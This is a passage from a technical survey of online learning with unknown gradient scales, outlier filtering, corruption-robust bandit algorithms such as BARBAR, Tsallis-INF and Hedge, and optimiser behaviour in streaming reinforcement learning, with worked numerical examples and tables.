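apart from logarithms, without knowing $G$ or $\|u\|$. The table compares the penalties for $G=1$ and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

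| Distance $\lVert u\rVert$ | Regret if the scale is known | Extra penalty, 2019 | Extra penalty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 125,000 | 2,501 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,001 |

The newer penalty exceeds the main term only in the last row, where the main term already allows a regret of 1 per round and the guarantee has little value. An earlier lower bound, which seemed to show that the cubic penalty was the best possible, covers only algorithms whose regret is proportional to $G$. Cutkosky and Mhammedi avoid it by accepting a term in $G^2$.

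Their method clips each gradient to the size of the largest earlier one, so the underlying algorithm never receives a gradient above the bound it was given. If a gradient exceeds that size by $b$, ignoring the excess can increase the regret by as much as $b|w|$, which is a problem when $w$ is large. The method therefore adds a small penalty $aw^2$ to the loss, only in those rounds. Since $b|w|-aw^2$ is at most $b^2/(4a)$, the harm from clipping stays limited however large $w$ becomes.

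Not knowing the scale can still weaken regret bounds in other settings. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) describes a method for data between the stochastic and adversarial extremes. The main term of its regret bound is proportional to $\|u\|$ if the maximum gradient is known and to $\|u\|^2$ if it isn't.

For a model trained on independent draws, earlier lower bounds show that uncertainty about both the distance and the size of the gradients can multiply the error. With 10,000 samples, a 1% chance of failure and each quantity known only to within a factor of 1,000, the multiplier is of order 20. Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder (2026), in *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail*, trace this to rare examples that may never appear in training but on which the model's output is very wrong. When the trained model makes a prediction too far from that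 of a fixed reference model, they clip it to a limit chosen on validation data. The multiplier then grows only logarithmically with the uncertainty.

### Filtering out the largest gradients

Cutkosky and Mhammedi's penalty depends on the largest gradient, even if that gradient came from a broken sensor. Outliers also harm learners whose parameters are bounded. After 100 gradients of size 1, the learning rate $D/\sqrt{\sum g^2}$ is $D/10$. One gradient of size 1,000 then lowers it to about $D/1{,}000$, and it can't recover because the sum never shrinks.

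Van Erven and colleagues count regret only on the clean rounds. Their filter needs a limit $k$ on the number of outliers. It keeps a list of the $k+1$ largest gradient sizes so far, including the latest, and discards the latest gradient if it is more than twice the smallest size on the list. At most $k$ entries can be outliers, so at least one is clean. Every gradient that passes is therefore at most twice the size of the largest clean one.

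Suppose $k=2$ and the largest sizes so far are 1, 0.9 and 0.8. If a gradient of size 50 arrives, the list becomes 50, 1 and 0.9, and the filter discards the gradient because 50 is more than twice 0.9. It also discards a second gradient of size 50. A third makes the list 50, 50 and 50, so the filter keeps that gradient. At least one of the three must be genuine, so the learner has to treat the scale as having changed.

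With gradient descent behind the filter, the regret on the clean rounds is of order $DG(\sqrt T+k)$, where $G$ is the largest clean gradient. The outliers can be arbitrarily large, and about $\sqrt T$ of them don't change the order of the bound. But wrong gradients of ordinary size still pass through the filter to the learner, and the bound stays finite only because the parameters cannot move further than $D$.

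Van Erven and colleagues also show that a fixed proportion of outliers is manageable if the gradients are drawn independently and the outliers are the largest ones. With 5% outliers in 10,000 rounds, $k$ is 500, but the extra terms in the bound for this case total only about 150, ignoring constants.

### Corrupted gradients and unbounded parameters

Without a limit on the parameters, even small corruptions can do great damage. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) ran a KT bettor for 400 rounds on the loss $|w-1|$ and reversed the sign of the gradient in the 20 rounds from 300 to 319. All the gradients had size 1, so no filter based on size could have caught the false ones. The parameter moved away from 1 exponentially fast. By a rough calculation, a bettor that starts with a wealth of 1 and is just above the target when the reversals begin reaches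 about 50 by the time they end. Gradient descent with a rate of $1/\sqrt T=0.05$ would have moved from 1 to 2.

Zhang and Cutkosky's remedy has two parts when the maximum size $G$ of the true gradients is known. The learner cuts every gradient down to size $G$, and it adds a penalty on large parameters to its loss. Corrupted gradients can add at most about $kG$ times the largest parameter to the regret, where $k$ measures the total corruption, and the penalty is just strong enough to cancel this. The regret is then of order

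$$\|u\|\,G\,(\sqrt T+k)$$

apart from logarithms, and they prove that this order is the best possible. If $u=0$ stands for a default action, the regret against it stays constant however much corruption there is.

If $G$ is unknown, the largest gradient seen so far is no longer a safe estimate, because it may be corrupted. The learner starts with a low threshold and doubles it only after $k+1$ gradients have reached it. This adds a term of order $(\|u\|^2+G^2)k$ to the regret bound. For $\|u\|=10$, $G=1$, $k=100$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound for known $G$ is about 2,000, and not knowing $G$ adds about 10,000. Zhang and Cutkosky don't know whether this factor of $k$ is necessary. Both versions also need $k$ as an input, which someone has to guess in practice.

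### The objection from control theory

Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, compare online learning with adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it steers a machine. Online learning theory usually assumes that the features and gradients are bounded. This is reasonable for a spam filter, since its weights don't change the words in the next message. In adaptive control, the features are the state of the machine, such as an aircraft's pitch and speed, and they depend on the controller's earlier settings. A bad update can make the aircraft swing more widely, which produces larger features and gradients. Engineers therefore have to prove that these signals stay bounded rather than assume it.

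Early adaptive controllers relied on rules of thumb. An experimental X-15 aircraft with such a controller crashed in 1967, and decades of research on robust adaptive control followed.

For a linear prediction with features $x_t$, Gibson and Acharya analyse gradient descent with the rate

$$\eta_t=\frac{\alpha}{m+\|x_t\|^2}$$

where α is between 0 and 2 and $m$ is positive. It shrinks when the features are large but doesn't fade over time. With α = 1, the step has the same form as PA-II's. If some fixed weights $u$ predict every outcome exactly, each update reduces the squared distance to $u$ by at least

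$$\alpha(2-\alpha)\frac{e_t^2}{m+\|x_t\|^2}$$

where $e_t$ is the prediction error. The weights therefore stay bounded without any projection. If the features are bounded too, the squared errors have a finite sum, so the regret stops growing. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts this constant regret with the order $\sqrt T$ that standard regret analysis gives for the same squared loss.

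The comparison favours control theory because it assumes a perfect linear relationship, while the $\sqrt T$ bound holds for any sequence of convex losses with bounded gradients. Gibson and Acharya concede that their model is "simple" by the standards of machine learning and that nothing in it is adversarial. Their convergence proof also assumes that the features are bounded, although they note that a full adaptive control proof would have to prove this.

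They also consider outcomes with a bounded disturbance. The learner then needs to know a region containing the true weights. Whenever its own weights are outside that region, each update also shrinks them slightly towards zero. This keeps the weights bounded, but the prediction errors are no longer guaranteed to vanish.

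## Small corruptions and partial feedback

In nearly all the methods described so far, the learner sees how every option did after each round. But a website that shows each visitor one advertisement only gets data on whether the visitor clicked on that one. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The data the learner gets depends on its choices, so a false outcome can do lasting damage by stopping the learner from collecting the data that would correct the error.

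### Two rules for choosing

The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB, gives each option a score and picks the option with the highest one. In the version that Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, analyses, the score of option $i$ in round $t$ is

$$\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and σ measures the noise (½ is enough for rewards between 0 and 1). The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner tries the option and grows very slowly otherwise.

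Exp3 adapts Hedge to bandits. It picks an option at random, using Hedge's weights as probabilities. It then estimates that option's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of picking it, and estimates every other option's loss as 0 for that round. Like the importance weights in active learning, the division makes up for the rounds in which Exp3 didn't pick the option, so the estimates are right on average but noisy.

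Because both the data and the choices can be random, most guarantees limit the pseudo-regret, which is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the option with the lowest expected total loss. On stochastic data, UCB's pseudo-regret is of order

$$\sum_i\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}$$

where the gap $\Delta_i$ is the difference in mean between option $i$ and the best one, and the sum leaves out the best option. Exp3's guarantee holds for adversarial data too, but it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options, apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the two expressions come to about 138 and 1,414, constants aside. The difference in practice can be much smaller. In simulations on stochastic data by Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, a standard version of UCB and Exp3 had roughly similar regret.

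### How one false outcome can last

Suppose visitors click on advertisement A 55% of the time and on B 45% of the time. A click is worth 1, and UCB runs for a million rounds.

1. UCB shows each advertisement once. A logging error records A's first reward as −5.2.
2. A's bonus after one try is $1.5\sqrt{\ln t}$. It reaches 3.9 by round 1,000 and 5.6 by round 1,000,000, so A's score rises from −1.3 to only 0.4.
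3. B's average settles near 0.45, and its bonus keeps its score above that. UCB therefore shows B in every remaining round.
4. Only new observations of A could correct its average, and UCB makes none. The regret is about 100,000.

With full feedback, the learner would have kept seeing A's results. After 1,000 rounds, the same error would have lowered A's average by only about 0.006.

A program that rejects impossible values would catch this error. But false results between 0 and 1 can have the same effect if they occur every time UCB tries A. By a rough calculation, that takes about 150 false results in a million rounds, because UCB rarely tries an option that looks bad.

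Zuo proves that if individual outcomes can be changed by any amount, total corruption of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ is enough to make UCB choose an inferior option in nearly every round. The value of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ is about 3.7 for a million rounds and 4.6 for a billion. A lower bound shows that any such attack on UCB needs at least this much corruption, up to a factor that grows only with $\ln\ln T$. Attacking a simpler rule that occasionally picks a random option takes more corruption, of order $\ln T$.

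Rules that discard options are fragile too. Active arm elimination tries all remaining options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that corrupting just the first $O(\ln T)$ of $T$ rounds can make it drop the best option.

### Going back to rejected options

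Lykouris and colleagues were motivated by click fraud, in which automated programs trigger a competitor's advertisement but don't click on it, so that it looks unpopular. In their model, rewards are drawn at random and an adversary then alters some of them. The corruption level $C$ is the largest change to any option's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. The adversary knows the probability that the learner will choose each option, but not which one it will choose. Random choice is therefore a defence, which UCB lacks because its next choice is completely predictable.

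No learner can avoid all the damage from corrupted feedback. If one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an adversary can make them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. Any learner then has to guess during those rounds, and loses $C/2$ in true reward on average.

Their algorithm runs many copies of active arm elimination and uses copy number $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. If the total corruption $C$ is 100, the seventh copy runs in one round out of 128, so on average less than 1 unit of corruption reaches it. This copy learns slowly but reliably, and whenever it drops an option, all the faster copies drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. Apart from logarithms, the corruption adds order $KC\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ to the regret, which is 2,000 in this example if there are two options with a gap of 0.1.

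Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduce this to order $KC$, or 200 in the example, with an algorithm that never drops an option for good. BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse", works in epochs that each last roughly four times as long as the one before:

1. At the end of an epoch, it estimates each option's gap using only the data from that epoch.
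2. In the next epoch, it picks options at random so that it tries each one a number of times proportional to 1/gap². A minimum value for the estimated gap, which halves every epoch, limits the number of tries.
3. It then estimates all the gaps afresh and repeats.

An option that looks bad still gets a few tries in every epoch, and false data stop counting directly once the next epoch is over. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is of order

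$$KC+\sum_i\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}\ln\Big(\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}\Big)$$

Corruption of $C$ during an epoch of $N$ rounds shifts the estimates by at most about $2C/N$. The learner acts on those estimates in the next epoch, which can be up to $4K$ times as long, so the added regret is of order $KC$. This explains the first term, and Gupta and colleagues give an example where their algorithm has regret of order $KC$.

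The theorem's settings are very conservative. With two options, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the first epoch lasts about 21,000 rounds, during which the algorithm picks both options equally often. At a gap of 0.1, this epoch alone adds about 1,060 to the regret.

### One rule for stochastic and adversarial data

An early approach to serving both kinds of data was to start with a stochastic algorithm, test whether the data still looked stochastic, and switch permanently to an adversarial algorithm if they didn't. Such a method can treat slightly corrupted data as fully adversarial. Zimmert and Seldin found a single rule, Tsallis-INF, that needs no test and no switch. It estimates losses as Exp3 does but replaces the exponential weights with

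$$w_{t,i}=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2(\hat L_{t-1,i}-x)^2},\qquad\eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t}$$

where $\hat L_{t-1,i}$ is the option's total estimated loss and $x$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. The formula comes from penalising uneven weights with a measure called Tsallis entropy, where Exp3 uses the more familiar Shannon entropy.

These weights fall much more slowly than exponential ones. After a million rounds at a gap of 0.1, the worse option's total loss is about 100,000 higher. Tsallis-INF then gives it a weight of about 0.0001, so it still tries that option about once in 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights with the learning rate that Zimmert and Seldin analyse for Exp3 would give it about $10^{-36}$.

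A weight of about $1/(\Delta^2t)$, which is 0.0001 here, is the right amount of exploration for stochastic data. Each try of the worse option adds Δ to the expected regret, so the total is of order $(\ln T)/\Delta$. More exploration would add regret, and less would make the learner too likely to settle on the wrong option.

The proof uses one argument for both kinds of data. With two options, let $w_t$ be the expected weight of the worse one. Leaving out smaller terms, the worst-case analysis limits the regret to a sum of terms $c\sqrt{w_t/t}$, where $c$ is a constant. On stochastic data, the regret also equals the sum of $\Delta w_t$. Doubling the limit and subtracting the exact value gives

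$$R_T=2R_T-R_T\le\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(2c\sqrt{\frac{w_t}{t}}-\Delta w_t\Big)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{c^2}{\Delta t}\approx\frac{c^2\ln T}{\Delta}$$

The second inequality holds because no value of $w_t$ can make the bracket larger than $c^2/(\Delta t)$. Corruption lowers the regret by at most $2C$ relative to the sum of $\Delta w_t$, so a similar calculation still works. The result is of order

$$\sum_i\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}+\sqrt{C\sum_i\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}}$$

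For two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this comes to 138 without corruption, 256 at $C=100$ and 510 at $C=1{,}000$. On adversarial data, the regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$.

The square-root bound doesn't contradict the unavoidable loss of $C/2$, because it counts losses after corruption. Ito (2021) explains in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* that this is the right measure if the corruption changes the experts' predictions themselves. If it affects only what the learner observes, the original losses matter. The two measures differ by at most $2C$, so Tsallis-INF's regret on the original losses is of order $C+\sum_i(\ln T)/\Delta_i$, without the factor $K$ in Gupta and colleagues' bound. Ito also proves that no bandit algorithm can improve on Tsallis-INF's dependence on corruption by more than a logarithmic factor.

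Zimmert and Seldin's proof for stochastic data assumes that only one option is best. Their simulations showed no harm from having several best options, and Ito reports that a later analysis covers this case.

They also ran simulations of up to ten million rounds in which one option was always better by the same margin, but the losses of all options switched between low and high in ever longer phases. The regret of both UCB and Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws a plausible mean for each option from a Bayesian posterior and picks the best draw, grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Both methods rely on each option's average loss over the rounds in which they tried it, so an option tried mostly in a good phase can look better than one tried mostly in a bad phase. The switches hardly affected Tsallis-INF. On ordinary stochastic data, Thompson sampling had the lowest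 regret, with a refined version of Tsallis-INF close behind.

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) gives a simpler proof of these results. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists extensions to problems where the learner compares two options at a time, picks a combination of options, or makes decisions that change its future situation. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) adds protection for a trusted baseline when the learner picks combinations, but its stochastic guarantee assumes independent draws and doesn't cover corruption.

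### Two versions of Hedge

With full feedback, the learner keeps seeing every expert, but corruption can still do lasting harm if the update gives early rounds too much influence. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, compare two algorithms that are identical when the learning rate is constant. Both use $\eta_t=\sqrt{(\ln K)/t}$. Hedge with a falling rate, which adapts well to easy data, applies the current rate to each expert's total loss:

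$$w_{t,k}\propto\exp\Big(-\eta_t\sum_{s<t}\ell_{s,k}\Big)$$

Online mirror descent multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta_t\ell_{t,k}}$ after every round, so each loss permanently keeps the rate of its own round:

$$w_{t,k}\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{s<t}\eta_s\ell_{s,k}\Big)$$

A program that stores only the weights and multiplies them with a shrinking rate is therefore running mirror descent, even if its author calls it Hedge. (Zimmert and Seldin describe their algorithm as mirror descent, but it applies the current rate to the totals, as Hedge does.)

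Suppose two experts' average losses differ by Δ, and in the first $C$ rounds an adversary makes the better one appear to lose 1 and the other 0. Under Hedge, the better expert is then $C$ behind and regains Δ per round on average, so it catches up after another $C/\Delta$ rounds. Under mirror descent, the false losses are weighted by the high early learning rates and the true losses by steadily lower ones, so the better expert catches up at about round $C(1+1/\Delta)^2$. The table gives rough figures for $C=100$, ignoring noise and counting regret on the original losses.

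| Gap | Round when the better expert catches up, Hedge | The same, mirror descent | Regret by then, Hedge | The same, mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 350 | 1,225 | 140 | 490 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 12,100 | 110 | 1,210 |
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 44,100 | 105 | 2,205 |

In round 12,100, a loss from the first round still has 110 times as much influence on mirror descent as the latest one.

Amir and colleagues prove that Hedge's pseudo-regret on the original losses is of order $(\ln K)/\Delta+C$, which is the best possible, and that Hedge achieves this without taking $C$ or $\Delta$ as input. They also prove that mirror descent's regret on an example like this one is either at least of order $C/\Delta$ or exponentially large in $\sqrt C$.

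In their simulations with two experts, mirror descent had lower regret than Hedge without corruption, but much higher regret with some corruption. The learning rates may explain this. After $t$ clean rounds, the rates that mirror descent has applied add up to about $2\sqrt{t\ln K}$, while Hedge's current rate times $t$ is only $\sqrt{t\ln K}$. Mirror descent therefore reacts about twice as strongly to a steady lead, which helps if the early data are sound.

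Ito later proved that if regret counts the losses after corruption, Hedge's dependence on $C$ is also a square root:

$$\frac{\ln K}{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln K}{\Delta}}$$

apart from constants. No algorithm can do better in order of magnitude. The worst corruption in Ito's lower bound is subtle. It leaves the best expert in front but narrows the gap for a long time, so that the learner needs more data to tell the experts apart.

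### What protection costs

The refined version of Tsallis-INF handles both stochastic and adversarial data, but its long-run bound on stochastic data can be up to twice the best possible. Zimmert and Seldin leave open whether this gap is necessary.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only pseudo-regret. Pseudo-regret can be low even if some runs go very badly, because other runs, in which the learner beats the best fixed option, offset them. Zimmert and Seldin cite a 2016 proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret on stochastic data can also have the best high-probability guarantee on adversarial data.

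Lykouris and colleagues adapt this proof to corruption. An algorithm with regret of order $(\ln T)/\Delta$ on clean data can try the worse of two options only about $(\ln T)/\Delta^2$ times, so there must be a long stretch in which it hardly tries that option. If an adversary makes the best option look worse before such a stretch, the learner tries it too rarely to notice when its rewards recover. For some corruption levels, the learner's regret is of order $C$ with a probability that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, even if regret is calculated from the corrupted rewards.

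Protection is much harder if the adversary sees each choice before altering the outcome. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) studies this case for options whose expected rewards are weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights. If the learner knows $C$, corruption adds a term of order $C$ to the regret, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. If the learner doesn't know $C$, the bound for the paper's algorithm has a further term of order $C^2$. Over a million rounds, that term is 10,000 at $C=100$, but at $C=1{,}000$ it reaches a million and the bound becomes useless.

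They also prove that corruption of only $2R$ can force an algorithm with a regret of at most $R$ on clean data into regret proportional to $T$. With $R=1{,}000$, corruption of 2,000 in a million rounds is enough. The adversary only has to act when the learner tries the option being made to look bad, and a learner with low regret seldom tries options that look bad. A learner can gain more protection only by exploring more, which increases its regret on clean data.

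Algorithms may tolerate even less corruption if the set of options changes every round. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives an algorithm for this case whose regret bound has a factor of $C^2$ when the total corruption $C$ is unknown. The bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ only if $C$ stays below order $T^{1/4}$, about 32 for a million rounds.

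An algorithm facing an adversary that sees its choices still needs some information about $C$. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a regret guarantee for known $C$ and explains that no algorithm can match it in general when $C$ is unknown. If an algorithm's regret on clean data with $d$ features is of order $d\sqrt T$, corruption of order $\sqrt T$ can force regret proportional to $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's algorithm needs only an upper limit on $C$, so its user can choose a high one to be safe, but this raises the regret bound even if the data turn out to be clean.

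## Neural networks updated on a stream

The guarantees for gradient descent in the earlier sections need a convex loss. On a convex loss, the slope at the learner's current parameters limits how much better any other parameters could be, and the regret proofs rely on that limit. Neural networks generally don't have convex losses.

Gradient descent can get stuck even on a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and should return the input unchanged. Weights of 1 and 1 do this, and so do −1 and −1. Halfway between them, at 0 and 0, the output is always 0. The gradient there is also 0, so gradient descent started there never moves, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

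Weights of 10 and 0.1 also fit perfectly, but they make the network far more sensitive to each update. For an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, one gradient step multiplies a small error by about $1-\eta(a^2+b^2)$. With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.8 at weights of 1 and 1, but −9 at weights of 10 and 0.1, so the step overshoots and leaves an error about nine times as large. A large importance weight causes the same kind of overshoot in a linear model. In the network, the overshoot comes from its own weights, which change during training, so a learning rate that is safe at first may not stay safe.

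Updating a neural network on one input also changes its outputs for other inputs. This happens in linear models too, for instance when two messages contain the same word, but there the size of the effect depends only on the inputs and the step. In a network it also depends on the current weights. Researchers lack comparable guarantees for networks, so they mostly limit the size of each update and test whether that works.

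### Adam after a sudden change

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. For each parameter it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

The usual settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, so the first average covers roughly the last 10 gradients and the second roughly the last 1,000. Both start at zero, and to correct for this, Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ counts the updates since training began. It then moves the parameter by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient never changes, this ratio is 1 and each step has size η, however large or small the gradient is.

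Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what happens if a gradient stays constant for a long time, then becomes $k$ times as large and stays there. After $n$ further updates, the step divided by η is

$$\frac{\beta_1^n+k(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n+k^2(1-\beta_2^n)}}$$

When $k=10$, the average gradient rises from 1 to 8.5 after 17 updates, but the square root of the second average only reaches 1.63. The step therefore peaks at 5.2 times its normal size, and it is still twice its normal size after about 280 updates. With these settings, even a much larger jump can't push the step above 6.6 times its normal size.

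A single false gradient does a different kind of harm. If one gradient is 1,000 times too large, then with the same two averages, the parameter moves about 32 normal steps in total, mostly within a few dozen updates. The second average then stays high, so the parameter takes about 5,800 updates to get back to half its normal speed.

Ellis and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Its training objective keeps changing. DQN, for example, learns to predict the future reward of each action and takes part of its training targets from an older copy of the network, so the targets jump whenever DQN replaces that copy. PPO collects data with its current policy (the rule that gives each action a probability), makes a series of updates, and then collects new data.

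The proposed remedy keeps both averages at each such change but resets the counter $t$ to zero. The correction factors then shrink the step as they do at the start of training. The table gives the step size as a multiple of η, calculated from the formulas.

| Updates since the change | Adam, tenfold jump | Counter reset, tenfold jump | Counter reset, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
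| 5 | 3.8 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 17 | 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On ten Atari games, DQN scored 65.7% of human performance when Adam's step counter was reset and 28.8% with ordinary Adam. Resetting Adam's running averages as well, which others had proposed as a way to remove outdated gradients, gave 23.5%. With PPO, resetting the counter beat ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 games, while resetting both did much worse.

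Overshooting probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. When Ellis and colleagues measured the gradients of PPO in another game, the jumps were only about 29% with Adam and 45% with the counter reset. By the formula, a lasting jump of 29% makes Adam's step at most 27% too large. Another proposal, setting $\beta_1=\beta_2$, prevents steps larger than normal, since an average can't exceed the root mean square of the same numbers with the same weights. It brought no improvement in these tests, although its inventors designed it for much longer runs. As the last column shows, resetting the counter also makes the steps much smaller when nothing has jumped. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the smaller steps help in the same way as the falling learning rates common in ordinary training.

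A learner can also adjust its learning rate during training. In *Step-size Adaptation Using Exponentiated Gradient Updates*, Amid, Anil and colleagues use a multiplicative update that raises the rate when the latest gradient agrees with the recent direction of movement and lowers it when the two conflict. They tested it on images of handwritten digits that they rotated to a new angle twice during training. AdaGrad lost accuracy after the changes, and adding the method improved its accuracy. However, the model was logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and they tested deep networks only on data that did not change. In those tests, a large image classifier without a planned learning rate schedule reached 72.4% accuracy with the method and 53.8% without it, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

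### Learning from one observation at a time

Most reinforcement learning with neural networks averages the gradients of many observations in each update, instead of updating on each observation separately. This removes much of the noise. The observations come from a replay buffer of stored experience or from a collected batch. A small robot may not have the memory for this, and stored data can mislead it after conditions change.

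*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) studied learners that update after every observation and then discard it. PPO and DQN performed poorly when restricted to one observation at a time, and an older streaming method diverged on simulated robots even with a learning rate of $10^{-11}$. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) attributes part of this instability to the strong correlation between successive gradients. When each gradient resembles the last, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

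Elsayed and colleagues' method limits each step to prevent overshooting. Take a network that predicts the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting slightly less. One update goes like this:

1. The learner computes the error δ, which is the latest reward plus 0.99 times the prediction for the new situation, minus the prediction for the previous one.
2. It updates a trace $z$, a fading sum of the gradients of recent predictions. This lets the latest reward correct earlier predictions too.
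3. It lowers the learning rate from η to

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta}{\max\big(1,\;\eta\,\kappa\,\max(1,|\delta|)\,\|z\|_1\big)}$$

4. It adds $\eta_t\,\delta\,z$ to the weights.

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace, and κ is a safety factor, usually 2 for this network. The absolute weight changes then add up to at most $1/\kappa$. With η = 1, κ = 2 and $\|z\|_1=50$, an error of 0.5 changes the weights by 0.25 in total, while errors of 10 and 1,000 both change them by 0.5.

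An update overshoots if it changes the sign of δ. Checking this exactly would mean running the network again after each trial step, so the rule uses an approximation. The approximation assumes that the output responds almost linearly to small steps, and that the gradients of two successive predictions differ by at most 1 for every weight.

The complete method also rescales the inputs and rewards, normalises the signals inside the network and starts with most weights at zero. It stores no past observations. On Atari games, it scored higher than published DQN results in nine cases and lower in six. When Elsayed and colleagues replaced the step limit with carefully tuned Adam, the learner stopped improving. It also stopped improving when they left inputs and rewards unscaled, so the step limit isn't enough by itself.

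In a later version of the paper, Elsayed and colleagues point out that the limit becomes too strict in large networks. Because it applies to the sum over all weights, each weight in a network ten times as large can move only about a tenth as far. Their new rule gives each weight its own limit. If $u$ is the change that the error and the trace call for, the rule updates a running maximum and divides by it:

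$$v\leftarrow\max(0.99995\,v,\;|u|),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\frac{u}{v}$$

No weight can move further than η in one update. If the rule divided by the root of an averaged square instead, as Adam does, a sudden spike could move a weight by up to 31.6η at a decay rate of 0.999. The drawback of the running maximum is that it takes about 13,900 updates to halve, so one faulty reading can slow down a weight for a long time.

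### Choosing the effect instead of the step

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, start from the change they want in the prediction. The prediction should move a fraction $f$ of the way to its target. If $g$ is the gradient of the prediction and there is no trace, this requires a learning rate of about

$$\frac{f}{\|g\|^2}$$

In the tiny network with an input of 1, $\|g\|^2$ is $a^2+b^2$, so the rule shrinks a small error by the same fraction whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1.

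This also avoids a weakness in the sign test for overshooting, which compares the prediction with a target that the update moves too. Suppose the predictions for the previous and new situations are both 0 and the reward is 1, so the error is 1. If an update raises both predictions to 10, the target rises to 10.9 and the error becomes 0.9. Because the error is still positive, the test detects no overshoot, although the prediction has gone far past its original target of 1. Elsayed and colleagues' limit on total movement is meant to prevent this, but it relies on the assumption about gradients.

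Sharifnassab and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. The table gives the average total reward per episode, first for the complete methods and then for the methods without reward rescaling.

| Robot | Intentional updates | Overshoot limit | Intentional updates, no reward scaling | Overshoot limit, no reward scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 4,898 | 5,423 | 558 |
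| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 4,830 | 3,986 | 573 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 2,113 | 2,094 | 295 |
| Humanoid | 6,227 | 4,920 | 5,534 | 1,011 |

The newer method's gains are modest when all the supporting techniques are used, but it depends much less on reward scaling. It still needs other techniques, such as normalisation inside the network. Without that normalisation, its score on Ant fell to 2,323, slightly below the older method's 2,541.

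In tests without traces on three robots, about 98% of updates changed the current prediction by between 88% and 107% of the intended amount. These figures don't measure how much the updates changed predictions in other situations. If $f=0.5$ and the gradient for the current situation has length 0.1, the learning rate is 50. In another situation, where the gradient points the same way but has length 1, the prediction then moves by five times the current error, which is ten times the intended change. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried a safeguard, but it didn't help on their benchmarks.

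### Robots that have to adapt

Those benchmarks don't change during training. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested streaming methods after sudden changes. They first trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, using PPO. It then kept learning for 500,000 steps under familiar conditions, before they jammed one leg, moved the goals or made the floor slippery and let it learn for another 1.5 million steps. (For the slippery floor they set friction to a negative value, which no real floor has.)

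The table gives the highest success rate in this last period, with the average over the period in brackets.

| Method | Jammed leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with batches | 41% (11%) | 6% (1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Streaming with Adam | 19% (8%) | 11% (3%) | 3% (0%) |
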